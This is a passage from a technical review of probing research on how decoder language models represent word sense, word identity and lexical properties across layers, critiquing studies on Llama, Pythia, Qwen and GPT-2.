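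Falling accuracy at the target word therefore doesn't show that the model as a whole is losing the word's meaning, since some of that meaning may by then be available at other positions. The accuracies also don't show that meaning moves from "bank" to the colon. One could test this by blocking attention from the colon to "bank" in selected layers and seeing when accuracy at the colon drops.

The result for the preceding token is also hard to interpret. To predict the second "bank", the model only has to copy the word, whichever sense it has. If the hidden state represented only the predicted token, it would be nearly the same for a river bank and a savings bank, and the test would fail to separate them. The hidden state must therefore contain something else that differs between the two cases. This could be the sense of "bank", but it could also be the topic of the sentence, since sentences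 about similar things tend to use a word in the same sense. Liu and colleagues don't report running the same test at an unrelated token in the second copy, which would help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy rose there too, the curve would mostly reflect a growing summary of the sentence.

They also describe the prompt's accuracy as rising monotonically, but it peaks at layer 21, so the last third of the network adds nothing to the score. Without the correction for the narrow cone, accuracy peaks at layer 28.

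### Adding the missing right-hand context

The score for the plain sentence understates what Llama 2 can represent, because the words that settle the target word's meaning often come after it. Repeating the sentence raised accuracy by 4.5 points but didn't move the peak to a higher layer, so missing context can't explain why accuracy falls after the peak.

Missing context doesn't explain the weak results for verbs very well either. Liu and colleagues point out that 19.2% of the target verbs come at the start of their sentence, compared with 14.3% of the nouns. But repeating the sentence gives every verb its full context, yet narrows the gap between nouns and verbs only from 8.1 points to 7.1. With the prompt, the gap is 2.4 points. Perhaps the model works out much of a verb's meaning at other positions, such as those of its subject and object.

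A more drastic remedy is to remove the causal mask. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) probed versions of Llama2-7B and Sheared-Llama-1.3B that earlier researchers had retrained with attention in both directions. During retraining, the models filled in masked tokens using the text on both sides.

The retraining did give the model access to later words, as tests on five-word sentences like "The lawyer questioned the judge" showed. In the original Sheared-Llama, a probe at the verb identified whether the object was animate with 50.8% accuracy, which is about chance. After retraining, its accuracy was 96.0%. But access to earlier words got worse. The accuracy of a probe at the last word in identifying whether the subject was animate fell from 94.3% to 76.6%.

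Probes on the target word itself gained little. The table shows Word-in-Context accuracy, using cosine similarity, and the correlation with ratings of concreteness in context from the CONcreTEXT dataset (Gregori et al., 2020).

| Model | Word-in-Context, original | Word-in-Context, two-way attention | Concreteness, original | Concreteness, two-way attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-Llama-1.3B | 57.5% | 51.8% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
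| Llama2-7B | 53.6% | 58.2% | 0.78 | 0.46 |

The Word-in-Context figures come from only 280 test pairs, and each has a margin of error of about 6 points, so they don't establish a change in either direction. The drop in concreteness is larger, especially for Llama2-7B. However, the retrained Llama2-7B started from the chat version, while the original was the plain version, so part of that difference may be unrelated to attention.

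A further round of contrastive learning, which trains a model to give matching texts similar vectors and other texts different ones, reversed most of the decline. Sheared-Llama then scored between 62.9% and 65.0% on Word-in-Context, depending on the variant, and Llama2-7B scored between 60.0% and 61.8%. BERT-large scored 67.9% on the same pairs.

This seems to conflict with the gain from repeating the sentence, but Feng and colleagues probed only the final layer, where word meaning should be hardest to read on this view. The retrained model also predicted each masked token from the position before it, just as an ordinary decoder predicts the next token. Two-way attention therefore gave "bank" more context, but the final hidden state at "bank" was still trained to predict the token after it. A fairer test would probe these models at every layer.

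Final layers may be weak for many word properties, as Tikhomirova and Wulff found, but the concreteness results indicate that they still carry some information about word meaning. Predictions from the final layer of the original Sheared-Llama correlate at 0.82 with concreteness ratings of words in their sentences. The correlation is 0.73 when the model reads the word alone, so the sentence also contributes. Some of this performance may come from memorisation if the same words appear in both the training and test sentences.

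### The sense test on newer decoders

Liu and colleagues tested only one model in one language, which they list as a limitation. Studies of newer decoders have used other tests of word sense, with mixed results.

*Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. It tests 21 models on homonyms, words with two unrelated meanings, using ten sentences for each meaning. The score is how much more similar uses with the same meaning are, on average, than uses with different meanings, measured as an angle and corrected for the similarity of random words. Llama-3.1-8B's best English score is 16.87, so uses with the same meaning are about 17 degrees closer together than uses with different meanings. The table shows where the score peaks in some of the decoders.

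| Model | Best layer, English | Best layer, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 (50%) |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 of 48 (100%) | 29 (60%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 of 16 (25%) | 16 (100%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 of 32 (19%) | 24 (75%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14 of 36 (39%) | 14 (39%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 of 28 (29%) | 10 (36%) |

The English results for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 are close to those for Llama 2, which peaked at a relative depth of 25% to 34% at the target word. The exception is GPT-2, which was also trained to predict the next token but separates word senses most in its upper layers, and in the two largest versions at the last layer. Size can't be the reason, since GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and Llama-3.2-1B has about a billion. Next-token training may push models towards an early peak, but it evidently doesn't guarantee one.

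The late Chinese peaks in Llama are less of a problem. The Chinese scores are low (5.61 to 6.66, against 14.77 to 16.87 in English), and Ma and colleagues describe the curves as flat in the upper layers, so which layer scores highest may be close to arbitrary. They conclude that no single depth is best for telling senses apart.

A study of Qwen3 also points to later layers. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Context and POS in Action*, timed 55 people as they judged whether Chinese homonyms had the same sense in two sentences. In Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the similarity between the two uses helped to predict these times only after layer 19 of 36, and most in the late middle layers. Response times may depend on more than the word's sense, so this isn't a direct test of where the senses are furthest apart. But it would be odd for the middle and upper layers to be the most useful here if they represented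 only the next token.

Some researchers already choose layers on the assumption that the view is right. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) predicts a model's hidden states from recordings of brain activity. It used layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B instead of the last layer because the last presumably represents more of the model's expectations about the next token. Layer 20 may well suit tracking a story, but it is far above layer 6, where Ma and colleagues found the clearest separation between senses of English words in the same model.

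### Whether less similarity means less information

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured both word sense and prediction in GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. For each ambiguous word, they compared the hidden states from two sentences that used it in different senses. They also converted the hidden state at every layer into next-token probabilities, as if it were the last layer, and measured how much the two sentences' predictions differed.

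In all three models the hidden states were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together, while the predictions kept diverging. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median cosine distance was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle layers and 0.42 in the late layers. The change was much smaller in Llama, from 0.48 to 0.55 and back to 0.48. Reading followed by prediction should produce roughly this pattern, although the peaks come later than Ma and colleagues found in related models.

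But the distances aren't compared with those between different sentences that use the word in the same sense. One pair is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". In the first sentence, only "The" comes before "bank", so nothing has yet indicated a river. The two hidden states will differ because the preceding text differs, not because the model has identified two senses. Scott and colleagues' control, which swaps the nouns in sentences like "The cat chased the mouse", rules out word position and grammatical role as the full explanation, but it doesn't rule out differences in the preceding text.

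Scott and colleagues did not correct their distances for the narrow cone that word vectors occupy. They argue that this makes the middle peak more convincing, because other work found the cone to be narrowest in the middle layers of decoders. In GPT-2, however, Ethayarajh found that random words point in almost the same direction at the last layer, which would pull any two uses of a word together there. This may be why GPT-2's senses converge at the end in Scott and colleagues' data but not in Ma and colleagues' corrected scores.

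Scott and colleagues conclude that the late layers still carry the distinction between senses in a form that cosine similarity misses. Their evidence comes from putting the hidden state from one sentence into the other and letting the model continue. Swaps in the late layers made about 95% of the top ten predicted tokens match the sentence the state came from, compared with roughly a quarter to a third for early layers. But in the last layer, the model predicts the next token at that position from the hidden state alone, so a swap there transfers the prediction whatever the state contains. In their example, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", the text is identical up to "bank", so the hidden states at "bank" are identical too and swapping them would change nothing.

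The swaps show that small differences in direction can greatly change what the model predicts, so similar hidden states don't necessarily mean that information has been lost. They don't show that those differences encode the sense of "bank". A probe trained to recover the sense from the late layers, and tested on words left out of its training, would be more direct evidence.

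## The view that word identity persists at every depth

Because the embedding stays in the sum that makes up the hidden state, a model could keep the word's identity throughout while adding more and more context. After the first few layers, the hidden state would then contain both what "window" means in general and what it means in this sentence, in proportions that change with depth, rather than the second meaning replacing the first.

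### Splitting a hidden state into parts

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured these proportions. They chose words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. For each word, they averaged the hidden states of its noun uses and, separately, those of its verb uses. They then wrote each average as a sum of four parts:

$$M(i,c) = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

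Here $M(i,c)$ is the average for word $i$ in class $c$, and $\mu$ is the grand mean over all words and classes. The item effect $\alpha$ is the word's mean minus the grand mean, and the class effect $\beta$ is the class's mean minus the grand mean. The interaction $\gamma$ is what remains of $M(i,c)$ after subtracting the grand mean and both effects.

Real hidden states contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but a single number is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the averages are as follows:

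| | Noun | Verb | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| light | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 3.5 | 6.5 | 5 |

The grand mean is 5. The item effect is +3 for "walk" and −3 for "light", and the class effect is −1.5 for nouns and +1.5 for verbs. For "walk" as a verb, these parts add up to 5 + 3 + 1.5 = 9.5. The actual average is 10, so the interaction is 0.5. The interaction is also 0.5 for "light" as a noun, and it is −0.5 for "walk" as a noun and "light" as a verb.

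The interaction is nonzero because switching from noun to verb adds 4 to "walk" but only 2 to "light". If the switch added the same amount to every word, the model would just be attaching a standard "verb" signal to an unchanged word. Squaring each part and adding up the four cells gives 36 for the item effect, 9 for the class effect and 1 for the interaction, so they account for 78%, 20% and 2% of the differences between the averages.

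With real data, each average comes from a limited number of sentences, so it is noisy. This noise would inflate the interaction, which is whatever remains after the other parts are subtracted. To correct for this, Houghton and colleagues randomly divided the occurrences into two halves and calculated the parts separately in each. They measured the size of a part by taking the dot product of its two estimates, so that real structure adds up and unrelated noise cancels out on average. When they tested the method on artificial vectors of known composition, they measured an interaction of 10.1% where they had built in 10%, and almost exactly zero where they had built in none.

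### What remains of the word at the last layer

They applied the method to 78 word forms that occur as both nouns and verbs, and to 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects, with at least ten occurrences of each word in each role. The hidden states came from six decoders with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Three were Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens of varied text, and three were OPT-BabyLM models of matching sizes, trained on about 3 billion tokens of the kind of language available to children.

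The table shows how much of the variation between individual hidden states at the deepest layer each part explains, for the words that can be nouns or verbs. The last column is the variation that the other three leave unexplained, which is specific to the context.

| Model | Item | Class | Interaction | Particular context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-BabyLM 125M | 36.3% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 56.4% |
| OPT-BabyLM 350M | 31.2% | 2.5% | 4.7% | 61.6% |
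| OPT-BabyLM 1.3B | 25.8% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 69.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 22.4% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 67.6% |
| Pythia 410M | 20.3% | 3.0% | 7.6% | 69.1% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 18.8% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 72.0% |

With the subject and object results included, the item effect explains 19–38% of the variation, the class effect 1–3%, the interaction 2–8% and the particular context 56–72%. Word identity therefore still matters a good deal after the last layer, though less than the surrounding sentence. The item effect's share shrinks as the models get larger in both families. It may be smaller still in models with many billions of parameters, which Houghton and colleagues didn't test.

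The last column covers many things, including the topic of the sentence, the word's position and its sense. If this study included the noun "window", the difference between a window of opportunity and a kitchen window would fall under particular context.

Houghton and colleagues tracked the interaction across layers using only averages, which leave out the differences between individual sentences. As a share of the structure in these averages, the interaction rises from less than 1% at layer 0 to 10–24% at the last layer for nouns and verbs, and to 5–9% for subjects and objects. It must start near zero because a word like "walk" has the same embedding as a noun and as a verb. The main findings are that it grows with depth and, for nouns and verbs, ends up larger than the class effect.

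Some interaction may arise just because the layers are nonlinear. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages, including some in which word and class effects add up. Nonlinear networks trained on these additive languages still developed an interaction, but it was tiny, with a median of about 0.6% in the widest networks.

### How context changes different words

In a decoder, the hidden states for the noun and verb uses of "walk" can differ only because of the words before them, as in "the walk" and "to walk". Houghton and colleagues tested whether the hidden state at "walk" just carries over information about "the" or "to", as it would at any other word. They trained a linear map to predict each hidden state from the one at the preceding token, using only words outside the study. On the words in the study, the map accounted for just 8–21% of the interaction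 at the deepest layer. A nonlinear map changed these figures by no more than three percentage points.

They conclude that most of the interaction is unique to the word's own representation. That is a little misleading, since only context distinguishes the two uses. The test does show that the same context affects different words differently, but even this needs a caveat, because attention can also collect information from further back than the preceding token.

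Probes gave a similar result. The team removed the class direction that all words share, then trained a separate probe for each word to tell its uses apart. Chance accuracy was 50%. At the deepest layer, the probes separated noun uses from verb uses with 90% accuracy in the largest OPT-BabyLM model and 94% in the largest Pythia model. They separated subject uses from object uses with 80% and 84% accuracy, respectively.

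The item and class effects are almost at right angles, so removing the class direction leaves over 99% of the item effect intact. But 7–24% of the interaction lies in directions that those two effects already occupy, several times more than expected by chance. So even within one layer, the word and its context don't occupy cleanly separate regions.

*ICA Lens* (2026) illustrates this mixture with four occurrences of "bank" in GPT-2 Small. After the embedding, each occurrence is represented by a different combination of lexical, syntactic, semantic and positional components, some related to finance, companies or investment. The example covers only one word in a small model, and the component labels are working interpretations, but the result is what one would expect if context accumulates around a word.

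### Whether the item effect represents the word

The item effect is whatever all of a word's uses have in common. In an early layer, that is presumably the word itself. In the last layer, it could instead be a prediction, because different words tend to be followed by different tokens. "Walk", for example, is often followed by "to" or "away", while "light" usually isn't. Even if the last layer represented only the next token, the average prediction after "walk" would differ from the average after other words, and the item effect would still be large.

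Houghton and colleagues repeated the analysis on the scores that the model gives to each possible next token. The item effect made up 58–90% of the structure in the averages, compared with 66–90% in the last hidden layer. The predictions therefore depend heavily on the current word, so a large item effect at the last layer is just as compatible with the layer having shifted to predicting the next token as with it still representing the current word's meaning.

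Houghton and colleagues calculated the shares of total variation only for the deepest layer. The same analysis of the middle layers would be more informative, because prediction should matter less there.

### Recognising words and their inflections

A more direct approach is to train probes to identify the word. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) did this for 25 models in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. One set of probes predicted the word's lexeme, which is the word regardless of its grammatical form, so "walk" and "walked" have the same label. Another set predicted its inflection, such as plural or past tense. The table shows the accuracy of linear lexeme probes in English at five relative depths, with BERT for comparison.

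| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 85.8% | 77.3% | 66.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| GPT-2 Small | 84.0% | 73.7% | 67.1% | 61.8% | 53.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94.4% | 81.7% | 69.4% | 79.2% | 72.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.0% | 92.8% | 86.5% | 82.9% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6% | 95.2% | 76.9% | 80.8% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 86.4% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% |

Lexeme accuracy starts between 80% and 100% and falls with depth, though not steadily in every model. It falls least in the large decoders, where a linear probe can still identify about three words in four from the last layer. Inflection accuracy stays between about 90% and 98% at all five depths in every English model.

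Li and Subramani also compared the hidden states with the output of attention alone. In the middle layers, lexeme accuracy was roughly 20–40% on the attention output and 60–90% on the full hidden state. This fits the idea that the running sum carries the word forward while attention brings in information from elsewhere.

### Surface form and lexical structure

The high accuracy in early layers is less impressive because probes can predict random labels about as well. Li and Subramani showed this with Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word form a random label. At the embedding of Pythia-6.9B, probes scored 98.0% on the real lexemes and 98.2% on the random labels, so selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was slightly below zero. The results for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were similar.

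A probe that memorises random labels this well can also memorise the lexeme of "walk" and that of "walked" separately. Its score would be just as high if the embeddings did not mark the two as forms of one word. The score therefore shows that early layers preserve the surface form, but near-zero selectivity is no evidence that they contain any lexical structure beyond that.

Li and Subramani describe lexeme selectivity as close to zero at all depths, but in their English results it rises noticeably after the embedding. In Pythia-6.9B, accuracy falls from 98.0% at the embedding to 77.2% at the last layer for real lexemes, and from 98.2% to 63.1% for random labels. Selectivity, the difference between the two, therefore grows to about 14 percentage points. In GPT-2 Large, it reaches 18 points a quarter of the way through the layers. The exact form becomes difficult to recover sooner than the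 lexeme does, so the evidence for lexical structure is, if anything, stronger in the later layers than in the earliest ones.

The same pattern appears during training. Across checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, lexeme accuracy peaked early and then declined, while selectivity gradually rose.

In Chinese, selectivity is practically zero at every depth, even where accuracy exceeds 90%. This may be due more to the control task than to the models. Chinese words hardly inflect, so most lexemes have only one form, which makes a real lexeme label almost as arbitrary as a random one. A better test would train the probe on "walk" and "walks" and test it on "walked", so that memorising individual forms wouldn't help.

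In the layers after the embedding, inflection selectivity is mostly between 40 and 60 points, which suggests that the probes do find grammatical structure. But there are far more lexemes than inflections, and rare words cause many of the lexeme errors. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the lexeme task may be harder, which would explain part of the difference between the lexeme and inflection results.

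### When a word is more than one token

Word identity isn't always present at the embedding layer. In Russian, lexeme accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B is only 31.5% there but 96.0% a quarter of the way through the layers, probably because Qwen's tokenizer splits many Russian words into pieces. Li and Subramani probed the last piece, which often isn't enough to identify the word until attention has added information from the other pieces. A small model trained only on Russian, whose vocabulary probably contains more whole Russian words, has 89.6% accuracy at the embedding layer.

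*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) tested a more extreme case by giving Gemma, Qwen and Llama models text split into single characters, then comparing their hidden states with the embeddings of ordinary word tokens. Between 51.1% and 96.8% of the usual tokens were recoverable, depending on the model and dataset. The input contained no whole-word embeddings to carry forward, so the models must have assembled the words from their letters.

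When a word spans several tokens, the identities of those tokens may become unreadable in the early layers. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token and nearby ones. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", accuracy for both the current and the preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. Accuracy did not drop this way at other kinds of token, and it declined gradually on ordinary text. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites information about the individual tokens as it forms a representation of the whole word or name.

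A fall in token identity can therefore mean that the model has recognised a larger unit rather than lost the word. Feucht and colleagues suspect that models also treat idioms like "break a leg" as single units, though the tests that showed the sharp drop covered only words and names. If "window of opportunity" is such a unit, the drop should occur at "opportunity", where the phrase is complete.

### When shared words outweigh shared meaning

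The evidence so far concerns whether a probe can find the word. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the similarity between whole sentences depends mainly on their words. Each test item has an anchor, a paraphrase and a distractor. If the anchor is "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase might be "The building contains the parked motorcycle", which has the same meaning in a different form. The distractor replaces "inside" with "outside", so it shares nearly all the anchor's words but means the opposite.

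At each layer, Rizwan and colleagues represented a text either by the average of its hidden states or by the last one. They scaled these vectors to equal length and measured the distances between them. The model succeeds on an item if the anchor and paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The success rate over a dataset $D$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$SR_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(a,p,d)\in D} \mathbb{1}\left[\, d_\ell(a,p) < \min\{d_\ell(a,d),\, d_\ell(p,d)\} \,\right]$$

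where $a$, $p$ and $d$ are the anchor, paraphrase and distractor, $d_\ell$ is the distance, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Three unrelated random vectors would succeed a third of the time.

They used two datasets. In CounterFact, the distractor usually asks the same question about a different person or place. In SugarCrepe++, which contains image captions like the motorcycle example, the distractor changes or swaps an object, attribute or relation.

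The study compared Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version, with two models trained to produce text embeddings. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions performed similarly up to about the middle of the network. Beyond that point, the instruction-tuned versions improved faster, but both kinds still failed often on SugarCrepe++ in the upper layers.

The embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact, where detecting a different name is enough. On SugarCrepe++ they did well when the main object changed but much worse when an attribute or relation changed, such as whether a pizza box was open or closed. Training a model to recognise similar meanings therefore reduces the influence of shared words but does not remove it.

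Rizwan and colleagues attribute the failures to overlapping words, but the test can't fully separate the effect of those words from the effects of other features. The motorcycle paraphrase changes the sentence's structure and subject as well as its words. As in the Word-in-Context test, "inside" and "outside" might also be clearly separated along a few directions in a layer while the representations of the two sentences remain close together. The failures were also most frequent around mid-depth, where token identity was hardest to read with the team's own probes, which would be unexpected if persistent token identity were the cause.

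The final words of a text create another problem for the last-token results. In one CounterFact example, the anchor and distractor both end in "originally from", while the paraphrase ends in "native to". The anchor and distractor therefore start from the same embedding at the position being compared, which gives the distractor an advantage over the paraphrase. Averaging over all tokens reduces this advantage, and on CounterFact it clearly improved the results of the pretrained and instruction-tuned models.

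### Consequences for scoring and editing

Rizwan and colleagues also looked for practical effects. They took 500 news articles with short reference summaries and had a language model write a distractor for each article that reused its words but conveyed none of its content. BERTScore, a widely used measure that compares texts by the similarity of their hidden states, rated the distractor at least as highly as the reference summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a model assigns to a text, did so in 20%.

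These failure rates are striking, but the distractors were designed to cause them, with instructions to use as many of the article's words as possible. The two scores also rely on models that are not decoder-only, so the result is a reason for caution about similarity measures in general but not direct evidence about decoders.

The second application, model editing, does involve a decoder. It changes a model's weights to alter one fact while leaving others alone. Rizwan and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with a method called AlphaEdit, then asked about unrelated facts. The model's top answer changed for 56.6% of prompts worded like the edit and 49.3% of prompts worded differently. An edited answer appeared among the top 50 candidates for 8.5% of the similarly worded prompts and 4.3% of the others. Similar wording made the side effects worse, but nearly half the answers changed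 without it, so most of the damage must have other causes.

### A gradual change or a sharp boundary

In one sense, word identity has to persist. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a decoder almost certainly gives different prompts different hidden states. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their hidden states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only for a vanishingly small set of them. It can't be zero for all weights, because some weights give the two prompts different hidden states. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore fall outside that set with probability one, and ordinary training doesn't move them into it.

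Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same hidden state. Their algorithm reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly from the hidden states at one layer of GPT-2 Small. It works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed hidden state.

So at every layer, the state at "window" in "There is a small window" differs from the one "door" would have produced. But this holds for practically any decoder, including one that works in strict stages. The algorithm also has access to the model and the states at all positions, and it can check each guess by running the model, which a linear probe cannot do. The theorem guarantees that the information is present, but does not establish how easy it is to read or how much of the hidden state it takes up.

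A word's share of the variance can change without changing how easily a probe can identify the word. Suppose the word contributes a variance of 1 at every layer, while context contributes 0 at the embedding and 2 at the last layer. The word's share falls from 100% to 33%, although its own contribution stays the same. Houghton and colleagues' item shares of 19–38% could therefore come from adding context alone. If the context occupied different directions from the word, a linear probe could still identify the word as easily as before. But in Li and Subramani's large English decoders, lexeme accuracy falls by about 7 to 21 points between the embedding and the last layer. The later layers seem to make the word somewhat harder to read, which counts against the strongest version of persistence, in which adding context leaves the word's representation intact.

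The results count more heavily against a sharp boundary. If a model replaced the word with its contextual meaning at some depth, a probe should largely fail to identify the word beyond that point, but it still succeeds about three times in four at the last layer of large decoders. A gradual version of the staged account is still plausible, since it requires only that context become more important with depth, and the growing interaction fits this well. Ghosh and Jiang's results are also compatible with it, because their probe could still predict much of a noun's concreteness in isolation from the final layer.

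Houghton and colleagues' method could test the gradual version on figurative language by comparing literal and figurative uses instead of nouns and verbs. The item effect would then be what is common to both uses of "window", and the interaction would be what is specific to its own figurative sense. Calculating each part's share of the total variation at every layer would show whether word identity weakens as the figurative meaning strengthens, or whether the two changes happen at different depths. The context that reveals which use is meant would need to come before "window". The same token would need to follow "window" in every sentence, to limit how much differences in the next token affect the result.

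## The view that the boundary depends on the readout

In Liu and colleagues' sense test, accuracy for the same Llama 2 model peaked at layer 8 when measured at the repeated target word, but at layer 21 when measured at the end of a question about it. If this is typical, a result like "layer 8" depends on both the model and the measurement, and the other views may conflict partly because researchers measured different things. In a strong version of this view, a property has a depth only relative to a given readout. In a more moderate version, the readout changes the depths of properties but not their order.

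### Three vectors for one word

Tikhomirova and Wulff tested how much the readout matters. They took 9,966 English words and 58 properties from psychNorms, a database that combines dozens of earlier studies of words. Sixteen of the properties measure how often a word occurs or how varied its contexts are. Most of the others are either human ratings, such as how pleasant a word is or how much it involves the hands, or records of how quickly and accurately people recognise a word or read it aloud.

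They tested five decoders with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and five encoders (models like BERT) with 0.3 to 0.6 billion. For each word, they extracted a vector in three ways:

- In the isolated method, the model receives the word and nothing else.
- In the template method, it receives the question "What is the meaning of the word window?", and the hidden state comes from "window".
- In the averaged method, it receives 50 sentences from the web that contain the word, and the vector is the average of the 50 hidden states at that word.

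They then trained a ridge probe on real ratings and another on shuffled ones for every property, layer and method, which makes over 60,000 combinations. Each score is an average over 50 fits.

Adding context, by either method, raised median selectivity by 0.112 and helped with all 58 properties. The averaged method did somewhat better than the template. Isolated words gave uneven profiles that peaked later, while words in context gave flatter ones that stayed at 80–90% of their maximum through much of the network. When a profile is that flat, a little noise can shift its peak by many layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff conclude that changing the extraction method matters about as much as changing the model.

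They infer that a word's properties need contextual processing before a linear probe can read them. That may be right, but the template adds no information specific to the word. The only text a decoder can use before "window" is "What is the meaning of the word", which is the same for every word in the study. A question about meaning may lead the model to make the meaning more explicit. Or isolated words may be a poor baseline, since decoders often have unusual hidden states at the first token of a text. The second explanation can't fully explain the gain, because encoders gained from context too.

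The averaged method also retains little of each sentence's context. In Houghton and colleagues' results for the last layer of Pythia 1.4B, the word contributed about a quarter as much variation as the particular context. Averaging over 50 unrelated sentences would divide the context's contribution by 50, so the word would contribute about 13 times as much as the context. If one of the 50 sentences for "window" was about a window of opportunity, that sentence would make up 2% of the average.

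The study therefore shows how the readout affects the depth at which static word properties appear. Each word has the same label in every sentence, so the experiment can't locate the point where a sentence starts to change a word's meaning.

### Onset, peak and centre of mass

To compare 58 properties across ten models, Tikhomirova and Wulff had to reduce each curve to a single number. Besides the best layer, they report the selectivity-weighted centre of mass:

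$$\mathrm{COM} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, so $\ell/L$ is relative depth. The gain $\Delta_\ell$ is a property's selectivity at layer $\ell$ minus its selectivity at the layer where it is lowest. The result is an average depth that gives more weight to layers with larger gains.

Take a model with four layers and two properties. The numbers are invented, but they could belong to concreteness and word frequency.

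| Relative depth | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concreteness, selectivity | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Concreteness, gain | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Frequency, selectivity | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Frequency, gain | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |

For concreteness, the centre of mass is

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0}{0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0} = \frac{0.325}{0.6} \approx 0.54.$$

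The value for frequency is about 0.45. Frequency also peaks earlier, at 0.25 rather than 0.5. But if "onset" means the first layer where selectivity reaches 0.6, both properties have the same onset, because both reach 0.6 at the model's first layer.

Onset, peak and centre of mass are different quantities, so concreteness can be decodable from the first layer and still have a later peak or centre of mass than frequency. With the averaged method, the decoders' mean selectivity over all properties was already 0.60 to 0.72 at the first layer, compared with 0.69 to 0.75 at the peak. *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* found an early onset and a later peak for concreteness itself. The early concreteness that Ghosh and Jiang found with their prompts is therefore compatible with a later centre of mass, but a peak in the early layers is harder to reconcile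 with a peak in the middle layers.

The centre of mass ignores how decodable a property is overall, so selectivities of 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 and 0 would also give 0.54. It also depends heavily on the layer with the lowest selectivity, which sets the baseline for all the others. If a different extraction method lowered the selectivity for concreteness at the first layer from 0.60 to 0.40 and changed nothing else, the gains would become 0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The centre of mass would rise to 0.66, although the peak would stay at the same layer.

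The choice of summary made a large difference in a 2019 study of BERT-large, which has 24 layers. Tenney and colleagues gave a probe a mixture of all layers, with learned weights. They also gave a probe more and more layers, starting from the bottom, and recorded how much each new layer improved the score. The learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20, but for many tasks the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7. Tenney and colleagues explain that shallow cues are enough to guess many examples early, while the hard ones need deeper layers. Both measures put the tasks in a similar order, from parts of speech to coreference, as the moderate version of the view would predict.

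### The order of word properties

Tikhomirova and Wulff find that measures of word frequency appear in early layers under all three extraction methods. Properties related to experience, emotion and social life, including concreteness and valence (how pleasant a word is), tend to appear in later layers. This order is plausible, since estimating how often a word occurs doesn't require working out what it means.

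The place of concreteness depends on the method, however, and is not especially late. When the properties were grouped into 17 categories and ordered by centre of mass, concreteness came fourth for isolated words, seventh with the template and ninth with the averaged method. Social meaning moved further, from fifth for isolated words to twelfth with the template. Changing the readout therefore leaves frequency before concreteness but alters the finer ranking.

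The order may also partly reflect what a linear probe can compute. One of the 58 properties, how accurately people classify a word as concrete or abstract under time pressure, comes last under every method, far behind the concreteness ratings. People presumably classify "chair" and "justice" easily and make mistakes on words in between, so accuracy is high at both ends of the concreteness scale and low in the middle. A linear probe can't compute a U-shaped function of a single scale, so even if a layer represented concreteness perfectly, the probe would need some other information to predict accuracy.

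Many of the properties also overlap. People learn common words earlier and recognise them faster, so a probe for age of acquisition can succeed partly by detecting frequency. Tikhomirova and Wulff acknowledge that selectivity doesn't separate such properties and caution against treating them as distinct modules.

### Decoders and encoders

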